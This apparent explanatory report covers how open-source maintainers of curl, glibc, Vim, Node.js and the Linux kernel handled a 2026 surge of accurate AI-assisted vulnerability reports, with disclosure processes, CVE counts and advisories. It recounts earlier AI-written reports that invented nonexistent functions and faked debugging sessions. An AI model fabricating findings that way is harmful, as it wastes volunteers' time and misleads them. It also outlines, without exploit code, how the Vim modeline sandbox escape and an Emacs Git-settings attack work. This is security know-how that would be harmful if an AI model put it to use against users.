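# Open-source maintainers on the flood of valid AI-found bug reports: curl, glibc, Vim and Node.js in 2026

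## How security reports reach open-source projects, and what had happened at curl by March 2026

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Its maintainers decide which changes to accept, publish new versions and answer reports of flaws, often in their spare time. Outsiders have always sent them such reports. In recent years, more of these outsiders have used AI, mostly tools built on large language models, to search for flaws, and for a long time most of the resulting reports were wrong. By early April 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had a new complaint. He wrote on LinkedIn that good reports were arriving faster than his team could handle them. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described similar experiences.

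curl is a command-line program that transfers data to and from servers, and libcurl is the library behind it, which other programs build in to do the same job. Stenberg estimates that up to 30 billion copies run in phones, vehicles, game consoles and online services, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference. glibc, the GNU C Library, supplies basic functions such as memory allocation and file access to the programs on a Linux system; the glibc project (2024) counts many of today's GNU/Linux systems among its users. Vim is a text editor popular with programmers and with the administrators of servers. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the web browser, and many companies build the server side of their websites on it.

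### Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs

The maintainers of all four projects treat only some bugs as security problems. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross a security boundary the project promises to keep. Vim had a clear example in March 2026. Its maintainer, Brabandt (2026), explained in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272* that opening a crafted file would run whatever commands the attacker had hidden in it. People often open text files from strangers, and an editor should display their contents without executing them.

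An ordinary bug is a real flaw that the project does not count as a vulnerability, and outsiders often find it hard to tell the two apart. Under curl's disclosure policy, small memory leaks, transfers that never end, flaws in the test code and most crashes that a malicious server can trigger are all ordinary bugs. The curl team treats these crashes as ordinary because a hostile server can already stall a transfer or send enormous amounts of data, so being able to crash curl adds little, and applications should survive a crash anyway. The team also rejects most problems that appear only when a programmer uses the library in ways that contradict its documentation.

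Deciding whether a bug is a security bug is harder for glibc, because a flaw in a library usually becomes dangerous only through the program that calls it. *The GNU C Library Security Policy* classes a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory reserved for some data) as a security bug if the data that triggers it could conceivably come from an untrusted source. A memory leak counts only if it causes harm in actual applications, not just in a test case built for the purpose. A bug that keeps the machine from starting does not count, since nobody could exploit it.

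Node.js's maintainers have written a threat model, a statement of which attackers and inputs the project defends against. They receive reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform that handles security reports for many projects, and their policy there is to judge every report against that model. One of the project's developers said in a talk on GitNation that it is not a Node.js vulnerability if a server goes down because its owner installed a malicious package.

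These definitions matter for every statistic about AI-found reports. A valid report points to a real flaw, whether or not that flaw is a vulnerability. The confirmation rate is the share of security reports that a project accepts as vulnerabilities. If someone reports a real memory leak in curl as a security problem and curl doesn't accept it as a vulnerability, the report is valid but lowers the confirmation rate.

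### One report, from submission to release

On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to find vulnerabilities, sent curl a report that went through every stage of the process. It concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store with a client. A site can mark a cookie as secure, which should stop an unencrypted site of the same name from replacing it. But curl compared the cookies' paths wrongly and, in one unusual case, read past the end of a one-byte block of memory. Depending on what lay there, curl either crashed or let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie, according to curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025).

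A security report starts out private so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled these reports at the time. Only the reporter and curl's security team of seven experienced maintainers could see the submission on HackerOne, and a team member replied within the hour on average. The team then triaged the report, which means they read it, tried to reproduce the flaw and ranked it to decide what to do. Triage took from a few hours to several days. The team dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to curl's public bug tracker. Some reports are duplicates of ones already submitted, but a maintainer has to read them to find that out.

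If the team confirmed a vulnerability, it agreed on a severity with the reporter: low, medium, high or critical. Competent people can differ on severity, and sometimes on whether a flaw is a vulnerability at all. The curl team rated the cookie flaw low. An attacker would have needed control of the unencrypted site, or a position on the network between curl and that site, and could not choose what the out-of-bounds read would find in memory. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the same flaw 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The CVE Program's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) lists both ratings. The curl team also decided that the flaw was a vulnerability in the library but not in the command-line tool, although an attacker can trick the tool in the same way.

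The maintainers added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code right away, without mentioning that they were security fixes, which allowed weeks of testing before the next release. They held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before a release. They rarely had to do this, because only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over about five years had rated above medium. The period in which a reported vulnerability stays secret while the maintainers prepare a fix is called the embargo.

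Each confirmed vulnerability also gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it assigns these numbers for its own flaws, and it reserved CVE-2025-9086 five days after Big Sleep's report. On 5 September the team gave advance warning to a private mailing list for Linux distributions, which package software like curl for users, so they could prepare their own updates. On 10 September, thirty days after the report, it released the corrected curl 8.16.0 with an advisory describing the flaw. The team then published the HackerOne report, as it did with all closed reports. The finder could claim a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a vulnerability, which in this case was $505.

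The other three projects follow a similar process, with some differences. At glibc, reporters may file most security bugs in public. The project has assigned its own CVE numbers since February 2024, when the CVE Program published *GNU C Library Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024). Under Sourceware's *Response Guide*, when glibc keeps a flaw under embargo, its security team must give the fix to the distributions' shared list first and never to a single favoured distributor. The rule is meant to stop part of the community from getting a head start. Under its *Security Policy*, Vim takes reports on a private mailing list, and Brabandt requests CVE numbers through GitHub. Node.js appoints one person to coordinate each case. Under its disclosure policy, the team checks the flaw against every supported version and keeps all fixes out of the public code until the announcement.

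### curl from May 2025 to March 2026

In early May 2025 Stenberg lost patience with AI slop, meaning AI-written reports that are wrong or invented. He announced on LinkedIn that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted it, It's FOSS reported. Every reporter now also had to declare whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the post, which ends: "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help."

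In one submission from that month, for example, the reporter claimed a new attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's transfer protocol, and supplied a demonstration, a description of the test environment and the output of a debugging session. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had spent far too much time on it. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake.

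In July, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl was receiving about two security reports a week, though eight had arrived the week before. Around 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The remaining three quarters or so included what he called human slop, bad reports in which he often suspected AI but could not tell. The low confirmation rate was therefore not due to AI slop alone. Each report took three or four of the seven team members between half an hour and three hours each, and some of them had perhaps three hours a week for curl in total.

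The statement of May 2025 stayed true for about three months. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg wrote that Big Sleep's cookie report in August was the first curl had received in which AI seemed to have found a real vulnerability, although he could not tell how much of the work humans had done. Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher who had spent months trying out commercial AI tools that scan source code, sent another accurate report in mid-September. He had found a buffer overflow in curl's code for Kerberos FTP, an old way of logging in to file servers. The overflow got no CVE, because that code was already so broken that nobody could reach the flaw, and the maintainers deleted the feature.

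Rogers told the Swedish trade journal Elektroniktidningen, in *AI slop?*, that he had hesitated to write because he feared ending up in curl's "hall of shame". Stenberg instead grew curious, asked where the findings came from and then requested the whole unreviewed list of more than two hundred suspected problems. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through it within a couple of days, and it led to about 50 separate fixes, none of them for a critical bug. The rest were some false alarms and many points that the maintainers thought too minor to touch or did not quite agree with.

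The team had expected the first list to be the only one. Rogers followed up with lists of 47 and 158 more, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle, who had reported a confirmed vulnerability on 23 September, sent about twenty more suspected problems. The total passed four hundred. In a later post, *Retrospective*, Rogers put the number of fixes at around 150 and credited one product, ZeroPath, with about 98% of the finds. He also passed on Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of ZeroPath's findings were false positives. That estimate is consistent with only about a quarter of the entries on the first list leading to a fix, because a correct finding may not be worth a change.

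Rogers found mostly small mistakes that everyone had missed. If a user resumed an interrupted upload over SFTP, a protocol for secure file transfer, curl could cut the file short without reporting an error. In TFTP, a very simple transfer protocol, curl failed to check that each packet came from the server it had first contacted, so someone on the same network could insert their own data. A memory leak in the login code had gone unnoticed for over a decade. The project had long run half a dozen conventional analysis tools and fixed everything they flagged, so the number of new findings surprised Stenberg. He did not call it a revolution, though. curl fixes several hundred bugs in a normal release, and 50 or even 150 more are a good contribution on that scale.

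None of this improved the confirmation rate, because Rogers had sent lists instead of filing each item as a security report, and most of the items were ordinary bugs anyway. At FOSDEM, around the beginning of February 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once been a real security flaw and that the figure was now one in 20 or 30. That is a fall from over 15% to 5% or less, in line with what he had counted in July. In the same talk he praised AI tools for finding more than 100 bugs that every other method had missed.

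The rate fell while curl was still paying for vulnerabilities. The bounty had run since April 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. A low-severity flaw earned about $500, and a critical one up to $10,000. Reporters were required to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, published in late January 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced that the programme would stop on the 31st to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". At the same time, the project left HackerOne and began taking security reports on GitHub.

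The move to GitHub lasted a month. GitHub emailed out the full text of each confidential report, and the team could not switch this off. The team wants all reports to be public once it has dealt with them, but it could not publish rejected ones and mark them as invalid. It also could not discuss a report without the reporter reading along, label slop for later statistics, or enter its own CVE numbers. On 25 February, Stenberg (2026) called the switch a mistake in *curl security moves again*. HackerOne became the official channel again on 1 March, still without payments.

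On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Three weeks later he found that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially", but he wondered whether the reporters had not yet found curl's new address on GitHub, and whether going back to HackerOne would let them in again.

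## The April 2026 LinkedIn post and the maintainers who confirmed it

After curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, reports arrived faster than before, but they were no longer the AI slop that had led Stenberg to end the bounty. He described the change on LinkedIn in early April, and The Register quoted the post on 6 April. He wrote that the slop reports had stopped over the last few months: "They're gone." He said the project was now getting an "ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all made with the help of AI, and that they came more often than ever and put the team "under serious load". Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes these passages and also reports Stenberg's view that better tools were the main cause.

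Stenberg made a similar remark around the same time that is easy to mistake for the LinkedIn post. On 3 April, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the AI slop tsunami had turned into a "plain security report tsunami", which now took him hours every day. He described "less slop" in that remark, but on LinkedIn he said there was none.

### Checking the post against curl's own numbers

Stenberg's weekly emails to a public mailing list fit "less slop" better than "gone". In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he mentioned that slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox. By *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, with HackerOne open again, he was still seeing obvious slop, though less than before the bounty ended. If slop disappeared completely, it did so only in the two weeks or so before the post, so "the last few months" is loose. Stenberg (2026) was more exact in *High-Quality Chaos*,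 a 22 April post on his blog, which dated the change to the day curl went back to HackerOne. The improvement lasted, and in October Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the reports typically accurate and correct, "even if much too wordy".

His claim about frequency holds up well. curl received 181 reports in 2025, or about three and a half a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). That was already roughly as many as in the two previous years combined. Stenberg counted ten new reports in the week before *[Daniel's week] April 4, 2026* and seven in the week after it. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* he gave an average of one every 20 hours, or about eight a week, a little over twice the 2025 rate.

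The reports arrived unevenly. Shortly after publishing his blog post about the avalanche, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* that several days had passed without a report. He wondered, half in jest, whether AI companies had raised their prices too far. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* he described a weekend and several following days with about ten new reports a day, more than curl had received in a typical week in April.

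The typical report that Stenberg called "really good" in April was a valid report of an ordinary bug, not a vulnerability. Of the seven reports he counted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, the team confirmed one as a vulnerability. He still called the quality high, and added that many reports concerned issues the team considered "just bugs" or, in several cases, unclear documentation. In his blog post later that month, he put the confirmation rate at 15 to 16%, slightly above its 2024 level, and wrote that a much larger share of the remaining reports than before identified a real problem. The number of vulnerabilities waiting for the next release still grew, from two on 4 April to three a week later and six on 18 April.

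Stenberg inferred that AI had helped with almost all of the reports. Reporters rarely told him which tool they had used, and curl's earlier rule requiring them to declare any use of AI had not worked. He relied on the wording of the reports and on the very detailed duplicates that now arrived, which he thought people could not have written unaided. The wording is evidence that AI wrote the reports, but a person could have found a flaw and asked a chatbot to describe it. The duplicates are somewhat better evidence of how people found the flaws, because strangers who run similar tools on the same code are likely to get similar results.

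The workload is harder to measure. If each report still took the security team as much time as in July 2025, eight reports a week would have taken between 12 and 96 hours. Good reports may well take longer than invented ones, because maintainers still have to fix the flaw after assessing the report. Stenberg noted on 11 April that very few of the people who reported security problems ever contributed a fix or helped with one.

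Steve M. Hernandez, a code security specialist quoted by Elektroniktidningen, said that more frequent high-quality reports still call for "triage capacity and decision consistency", and that the difficulty was shifting from filtering out noise to keeping pace with reports that matter. By capacity he meant having enough people and hours to judge each report. A team in a hurry may also decide inconsistently, calling a flaw a vulnerability one week and an ordinary bug the next. Stenberg came close to this on Friday 17 April, when he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then reclassified it as a bug.

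### The replies from glibc, Vim and Node.js

Several maintainers of other projects backed Stenberg in the discussion under his post. Elektroniktidningen reports that they included the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, but doesn't name or quote them. The article is evidence that they agreed with him in general. It doesn't show whether they were getting more reports, better reports or both, how large the change was, or whether each of them spoke for a whole security team or only for themselves.

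Willy Tarreau is the only maintainer besides Stenberg quoted in the article. He maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads incoming web traffic across several servers. He had seen the same flaw reported several days in a row and argued that embargoes were becoming pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find.

### Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman on the Linux kernel

Tarreau also helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and he gave figures for its private security list. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the past year that had grown to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026 the list had been getting between five and ten a day, with Fridays and Tuesdays the worst. Tarreau had made this statement on LWN, a news site for Linux developers,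 by 31 March, so he was not simply echoing Stenberg's LinkedIn post. Willison (2026) reproduced it on 3 April.

Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, more than ten times the level of two years before. Tarreau was estimating, and he hedged the earlier numbers with "maybe" and "probably", but his estimates would have to be very far off for there to have been no rise. He also described two consequences that he is unlikely to have misremembered. The team had brought in more maintainers to help, and every day it now saw two people report the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

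He did not know how long it would go on. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reply on LWN, rgmoore (2026) quoted Tarreau's suspicion that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones. If so, the reports would be clearing a long backlog and should eventually slow down. rgmoore added that developers would have to check new code just as closely before accepting it, or the backlog would fill up again.

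Tarreau said that most of the new reports were correct, but changes he proposed that month to the kernel's instructions for reporters show that a correct report could still concern a bug that was already fixed or was not a security bug. On 2 April, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote that a significant part of the reports concerned bugs that developers had already fixed, and that 80% of the security team's work was finding out which maintainers a report concerned and passing it on. On 26 April, he wrote in a second set of *Documentation* changes (2026) that most of the bugs sent to the security team were ordinary bugs, which reporters had mistaken for security bugs because they misunderstood the kernel's threat model. He added that some reports written with AI were so poor or inaccurate that overloaded maintainers had to ignore them.

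These statements are compatible because a report can describe a real mistake in the code and still be wrong about who could exploit it, or arrive after someone else has fixed the mistake. Five to ten reports a day therefore does not mean five to ten vulnerabilities a day. The kernel's experience was much like curl's in this respect.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, described the change as sudden. He told Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols of The Register that months earlier, kernel developers had been getting obviously wrong reports, which they found rather funny. Then the reports became good and real. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said (quoted in Willison, 2026). Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) had carried the interview by 28 March, which puts the switch at about the end of February.

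Kroah-Hartman gave no count of reports, but he described a small experiment. He typed what he called "a really stupid prompt" into an AI tool and got back 60 problems in the kernel, each with a proposed fix. About a third of the fixes were wrong, though even those pointed to "a relatively real problem". The rest were right but needed cleaning up and better descriptions before anyone could merge them. This was a single run and he was the only judge, but it suggests where the volume comes from, since anyone with access to such a tool could have produced a similar list with very little effort.

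He was calmer than Stenberg about the load. He said the individual bugs were tiny and the kernel had a large, widely distributed team that could handle them. He worried more about smaller projects. Tarreau's account of having to bring in more people was already slightly at odds with that view, and in May Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, warned in a release announcement that the private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to TechSpot.

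Kroah-Hartman also said that the security teams of the major open-source projects talk to one another informally and often, and that all of them were seeing the same thing. The second claim was too sweeping for March 2026. On 10 March, about two weeks after the switch by Kroah-Hartman's dating, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) carried complaints from maintainers that their inboxes were filling up with AI-written reports that lacked specific details and legitimate errors.

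The likeliest explanation is that projects noticed the change at different times. Tarreau placed it at the beginning of the year, Kroah-Hartman near the end of February and Stenberg in March. By May the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source security, was describing the early flood as mostly slop and reporting a marked improvement in quality "a few months into 2026". OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) is a general assessment and doesn't establish how many projects had seen the improvement.

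### Stenberg's Mastodon poll

In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing the same trend. By 11 April more than twenty had told him that they were getting more reports of decent quality. His blog post of 22 April listed 28 projects, including curl itself. Among the others are the Firefox browser, the programming languages Python and Ruby, the version-control system git, the network analyser Wireshark, the photo server Immich, HAProxy, the Linux kernel and glibc.

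Stenberg rightly called the poll "unscientific". He described the trend before asking whether others saw it, and the people who answered were those who happened to see the question and chose to reply. A maintainer who receives many reports has more reason to reply than one who receives few. Stenberg listed the projects whose maintainers said yes but didn't say how many said no. He mentioned that report volumes varied between projects but published no figures.

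The 27 confirmations are also not fully independent. Tarreau works on both HAProxy and the kernel, so he could have answered for both. If security teams compare notes as often as Kroah-Hartman said, they may also have started describing their experiences in similar terms.

Because the respondents selected themselves, the poll can't show what share of open-source projects had a flood of good reports in April 2026. Self-selection matters much less when asking whether the flood was peculiar to curl. Eager respondents can make a trend look more common than it is, but they are unlikely to have made up the reports they received, and the projects on the list have different maintainers, code and ways of receiving reports. Some don't use HackerOne at all. The kernel takes its security reports by email, and Tarreau's figures show a steeper rise there than at curl.

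glibc is the only one of the three projects from the LinkedIn discussion that appears on the list. The absence of Vim and Node.js proves little, since their maintainers may never have seen the question, and Stenberg ended the list with an ellipsis and assumed that many more projects would have said the same. But it leaves their support for him resting on a single sentence in Elektroniktidningen, without a name, a quotation or a number.

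## What the records of glibc and Vim show

Both glibc and Vim publish an advisory, a short public notice, for each vulnerability they accept. These advisories provide a partial check on the claims of the maintainers who backed Stenberg on LinkedIn. They can show whether confirmed vulnerabilities became more frequent, roughly when that happened, and in some cases who found them. They can't show how many reports came in or what share were correct, because rejected reports, duplicates and reports of ordinary bugs don't get advisories.

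### Vulnerabilities per year

The GNU C Library's advisory directory lists five advisories for 2023, eight for 2024 and five for 2025. The 2026 series has at least 17, since *CVE-2026-19499*, a page on the Debian Linux distribution's tracker of known flaws, refers to the seventeenth. On 1 December, Debian's *glibc* page listed 23 flaws with 2026 numbers as unfixed in Debian 12, an older release. The glibc project had published at least six others that year, bringing the total to at least 29 flaws.

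Debian listed 36 Vim flaws with 2023 CVE numbers, 8 with 2024 numbers and 13 with 2025 numbers. By 19 June, the list already had 25 with 2026 numbers. Newer entries in Debian's *vim* brought that count to at least 42 by 2 December. The site stack.watch, which counts CVEs by product, gives similar yearly figures for glibc and Vim in *Glibc GNU Glibc* and *Vim Vim*, but its 2026 totals are undated.

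| Year | GNU C Library: glibc advisories | stack.watch: glibc CVEs | Debian: Vim CVEs | stack.watch: Vim CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 8 | 36 | 39 |
| 2024 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 2026 | at least 17 | 20 so far | at least 42 | 47 so far |

glibc therefore had nearly five times as many confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, and Vim had three to four times as many. Anyone who relied on glibc's release notes would have missed this. In July, Coopersmith (2026), in *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*, pointed to the three fixes listed there, although at least ten glibc vulnerabilities had become public since March.

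Both increases had started before the LinkedIn discussion. At least nine glibc vulnerabilities became public between January and the first days of April, more than in all of 2025. Vim's maintainers had fixed eleven vulnerabilities by 30 March, almost as many as in all of the previous year. The glibc increase continued after the spring. Twelve of the 23 glibc flaws open in Debian 12 are missing from the list for Debian 11, which stopped changing on 30 August. All twelve affect Debian 11's version of glibc, so they probably became public after that date.

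CVE counts can also rise for reasons other than AI. Vim's record year was 2022, when stack.watch counted 113 CVEs, more than twice its latest figure for 2026. A likely cause was huntr.dev, a website that paid people to report and fix flaws in open-source software. In a 2021 exchange preserved by Linux From Scratch, a project that teaches people to build their own Linux system, Coopersmith noted that three new Vim CVEs had all come through huntr.dev. He also doubted that any of them crossed a security boundary in normal use. Most of Debian's Vim entries for 2022 use the same formulaic wording, which is consistent with many reports coming from one platform.

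glibc has had no comparable peak. Its yearly count on stack.watch stayed between 6 and 11 from 2018 to 2025. The project gained the power to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024, which might have led it to assign more of them, but the count for 2025 was lower than the one for 2024. The jump in 2026 therefore needs another explanation, and a new way of finding flaws is a plausible one.

A CVE count also overstates the number of separate mistakes. glibc has two 2026 CVE numbers for one error that appears in the code for two Japanese character sets and can trap a program in an endless loop when its output buffer fills up halfway through a character pair. In Vim, 18 of the 37 flaws with 2026 CVE numbers that remained open in Debian 12 are in the built-in file browser, the code that reads spelling files, or the scripts that suggest code completions. Some resulted from incomplete fixes.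 Vim's developers first stopped the Python completion script from running import statements in a hostile file. They then had to close a second route through function and class definitions, and a third through the documentation text inside them.

Many of the flaws are very old. One of glibc's January vulnerabilities affects every version since 2.0, released in 1997, and several of the others go back to versions 2.2 and 2.3 from the early 2000s. This fits Tarreau's suspicion that people are working through a long backlog, but it doesn't establish how they are doing it.

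### How a bug in glibc becomes a vulnerability

Most glibc vulnerabilities depend on how a program calls the library. For example, a function that overflows when given a very long name becomes dangerous when a program passes it a name typed by a stranger instead of a short, fixed one.

The glibc security policy applies a test called service breakage to memory leaks, crashes through deep recursion and some other bugs. To meet it, a bug must let an attacker run code through a client program, or crash or take over a server, and it must do so in a real application. If the application uses the library according to the language standard or the manual and is still insecure, the glibc team considers the library at fault.

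In *iconv*, Ma (2026) reported on 12 March that glibc could abort a program while converting text from two IBM character sets, a bug tracked as CVE-2026-4046. Some characters in these sets expand into two. If the program's output buffer had room for only one of them, an internal consistency check failed and the program stopped. Ma supplied a small test program and asked whether this was a security bug.

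Florian Weimer, a glibc developer at Red Hat, answered about four hours later that it was, because such a crash can make mail folders inaccessible in the email program mutt. The mistake was in glibc, but an attacker needed a program like mutt to exploit it. The sender of an email chooses its character set, so a stranger could send a message that crashes mutt whenever the recipient opens the folder containing it.

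According to Sourceware's response guide, the team rotates new reports among its members to spread the work and keep everyone in practice. The assigned member must tell the reporter whether the team considers the flaw a security issue and, if not, how the policy led to that decision. If it is a security issue, the member reserves a CVE number and agrees with the reporter on whether to keep the flaw secret. The team generally keeps a flaw secret only when a demonstration proves that attackers can exploit an existing application. The member then finds the change that introduced the flaw, helps write the patch, a test and the advisory, and makes sure the patch reaches every maintained version.

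Fixing even a small flaw takes a lot of work. Weimer's fix for CVE-2026-4046 entered the main code on 16 April, five weeks after the report. By 21 April another developer, Aurelien Jarno, had copied it into eight older versions of glibc. A team that does this about thirty times a year instead of six has much more work, even if none of the reports are worthless.

The other vulnerabilities from that spring depend even more on unusual programs. *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-20* (O'Donell, 2026) describes CVE-2026-5450, a one-byte overflow in scanf, a family of functions that read formatted input. The overflow occurs only when a program uses a rare instruction to read more than 1,024 characters into newly reserved memory. O'Donell, who also works on glibc at Red Hat, noted that this instruction has no notable use in the major Linux distributions. CVE-2026-5928 can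 make glibc read memory in front of a buffer when a program pushes a character back into its input, but only with an ambiguous character encoding, which excludes the standard Unicode ones.

CVE-2026-5435 and CVE-2026-6238 are flaws in functions that print internet name records for debugging. Attackers could supply records that make glibc write up to six bytes too far or read memory it shouldn't. But O'Donell (2026) explained in *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-28* that glibc doesn't use these functions to look up names and that the project has discouraged their use since 2021.

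*The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-03-23* (O'Donell, 2026) describes a flaw that lets a malicious name server return a hostname containing characters with a special meaning to the command line. An application that inserted the name into a command without checking it could run the attacker's commands. The team published the advisory although it knew of no application that did this.

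The policy also excludes certain bugs from the security category. A crafted search pattern that makes glibc's regular expression code very slow or exhausts its memory is an ordinary bug, because the developers consider such behaviour very hard to avoid. A pattern that causes a buffer overflow or an endless loop is a security bug. Enormous memory use by wordexp, a function that expands abbreviations such as a tilde for a user's home directory, is also exempt. The exemption didn't cover a wordexp flaw that *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-28* (Zanella Netto, 2026) announced in August, despite the date in its title. The function copied a username of any length onto the stack, a limited area of working memory, and the policy counts this as a security bug if the name could come from an untrusted source. A person or an AI tool that doesn't know these rules could easily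 report a real bug in the wrong category.

CVE-2026-8674, unlike some other glibc flaws of 2026, affects ordinary programs. It crashes any process that looks up internet names after the system has accepted an overlong search domain. Networks often supply the search domain automatically, so an attacker on the local network may be able to trigger the crash.

### Who found the glibc flaws

O'Donell and Zanella Netto announced ten of the 2026 advisories between January and August. One credits an AI security firm, and none credits an AI tool. *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-01-16 (part 2)* (O'Donell, 2026) credits Igor Morgenstern of the AI security firm Aisle for CVE-2026-0915. Stanislav Fort, also of Aisle, had sent curl lists of suspected bugs in 2025. The glibc bug sent leftover memory contents to the name server as part of the query when a program asked for the name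 of network zero.

In another January flaw, CVE-2026-0861, a program that requested memory with an extremely large alignment could cause a calculation to overflow and corrupt its own memory. Debian's *glibc* (2026) notice describes the flaw but does not name a finder.

None of the five spring flaws is credited to AI. Ma reported CVE-2026-4046, CVE-2026-5450 and CVE-2026-5928, someone called shinobu reported CVE-2026-5435, and the advisory for CVE-2026-6238 names nobody. But glibc's advisory format has a field for the person or organisation that reported a flaw and none for how the flaw was found, so a researcher who found one with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would be listed in the same way as one who found it by reading the code.

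It is unknown whether AI found the spring group, but there are some hints that it did. Ma's three flaws were in quite different parts of the library and became public within eight days, although a skilled person can also find three bugs in that time without AI. In *fix CVE-2026-4046, CVE-2026-5450, and CVE-2026-5928 in glibc*, Xi Ruoyao, a Linux From Scratch developer who prepared fixes for the flaws, remarked that he was "really not a fan" of AI-assisted vulnerability mining but that it was already happening. He didn't explain how he knew, and he wasn't writing on behalf of glibc.

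AI use is easier to see in the fixes. Weimer noted that he wrote his fix for CVE-2026-4046 with the help of a language model and that Claude generated most of the test case. A review with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then showed that the first version of the test did not run the new code.

Neither project's maintainers appear to have published a fuller statement on the volume or accuracy of the reports they receive. For glibc there is the "yes" in Stenberg's poll, and for Vim only the sentence in Elektroniktidningen.

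### A one-line prompt and CVE-2026-34714

One Vim vulnerability has a well-documented link to AI. In late March, Hung Nguyen, a researcher at the security company Calif, told Claude that somebody had mentioned an unknown flaw in Vim that runs an attacker's code when a user opens a file. He asked Claude to find it. Calif published the prompt, which is two short sentences. Claude found the flaw that Brabandt later described in Vim's advisory.

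The flaw involves modelines, which are lines in a text file that set editor options for that file, such as the width of a tab. Because modelines let whoever wrote the file affect the reader's editor, Vim has two protections. It blocks modelines from setting options that contain code unless the user has allowed this, and it runs code from untrusted places in a sandbox, a restricted mode in which dangerous commands don't work.

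Each protection had a gap. In 2025 Vim's developers added a panel that lists open tabs but forgot to mark its option as one that can contain code, so a modeline could put code in it. Vim still ran that code in the sandbox, but a function that schedules commands for later didn't check whether it was being called from there. By the time a scheduled command ran, Vim had left the sandbox, and the command had all the user's permissions. Claude had to find both gaps and combine them, because neither was enough alone.

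Nguyen (2026), in *vim vs emacs vs Claude*, dated the discovery to 28 March and his report to Vim to 29 March. He had tried the attack on a copy of Vim compiled that week and supplied a file that demonstrated it. The maintainers released a fix on 30 March. The prompt had asserted that a flaw existed, and a language model may invent one to satisfy such a request, so it was important that the maintainers could check the flaw by opening Nguyen's file.

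The episode shows that a very short prompt can be enough to find a serious flaw. Calif didn't say how many prompts found nothing, so how often this works is unknown. Nguyen was also a professional who could recognise a real result and report it properly.

Vim's developers fixed a second flaw of the same kind, CVE-2026-34982, four small releases later. Three more options lacked the same marking, and another function lacked the same check. In May the developers fixed an option that a modeline could fill with commands, which Vim ran when the user asked it to complete a file name.

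An AI security firm reported at least one other Vim vulnerability. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, the firm, Aisle, reported CVE-2026-43961 to Red Hat on 21 April. The flaw let a file with a crafted name run commands when a user marked it in Vim's file browser. In June, Debian already listed the flaw as fixed in its newest version, but the public CVE record appeared only on 19 August. Yearly counts can therefore lag months behind the reports.

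So at least two of the 42 or more Vim vulnerabilities have a known connection to AI. Most credits go to individuals, and Vim's notices, like glibc's, tend to omit how the flaw was found. In February, for example, Vim (2026) thanked Haein Lee for reporting an overflow in an old interface to other programming tools and for providing detailed demonstration code. Rahul Hoysala, whom glibc credits with finding a flaw made public in April, also found a Vim flaw that appears in OSV's *USN-8101-1* (2026), a copy of a March notice from the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Someone who finds vulnerabilities in two unrelated projects within a few months may well be using a tool that works on any code, but may also just be good at finding vulnerabilities.

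### The dispute over GNU Emacs

Nguyen joked that he would switch to GNU Emacs, Vim's traditional rival, and gave Claude a similar prompt for it. Claude found a way to run commands there too. When a user opens a file, Emacs checks whether it belongs to a project managed with Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code. If so, Emacs runs Git to check the file's status. Git first reads the settings in the project's hidden folder, and one of these can name a helper program for Git to run. An attacker could send someone an archive containing a harmless text file and a hidden folder whose settings name the attacker's program. Opening the text file in Emacs would start that program.

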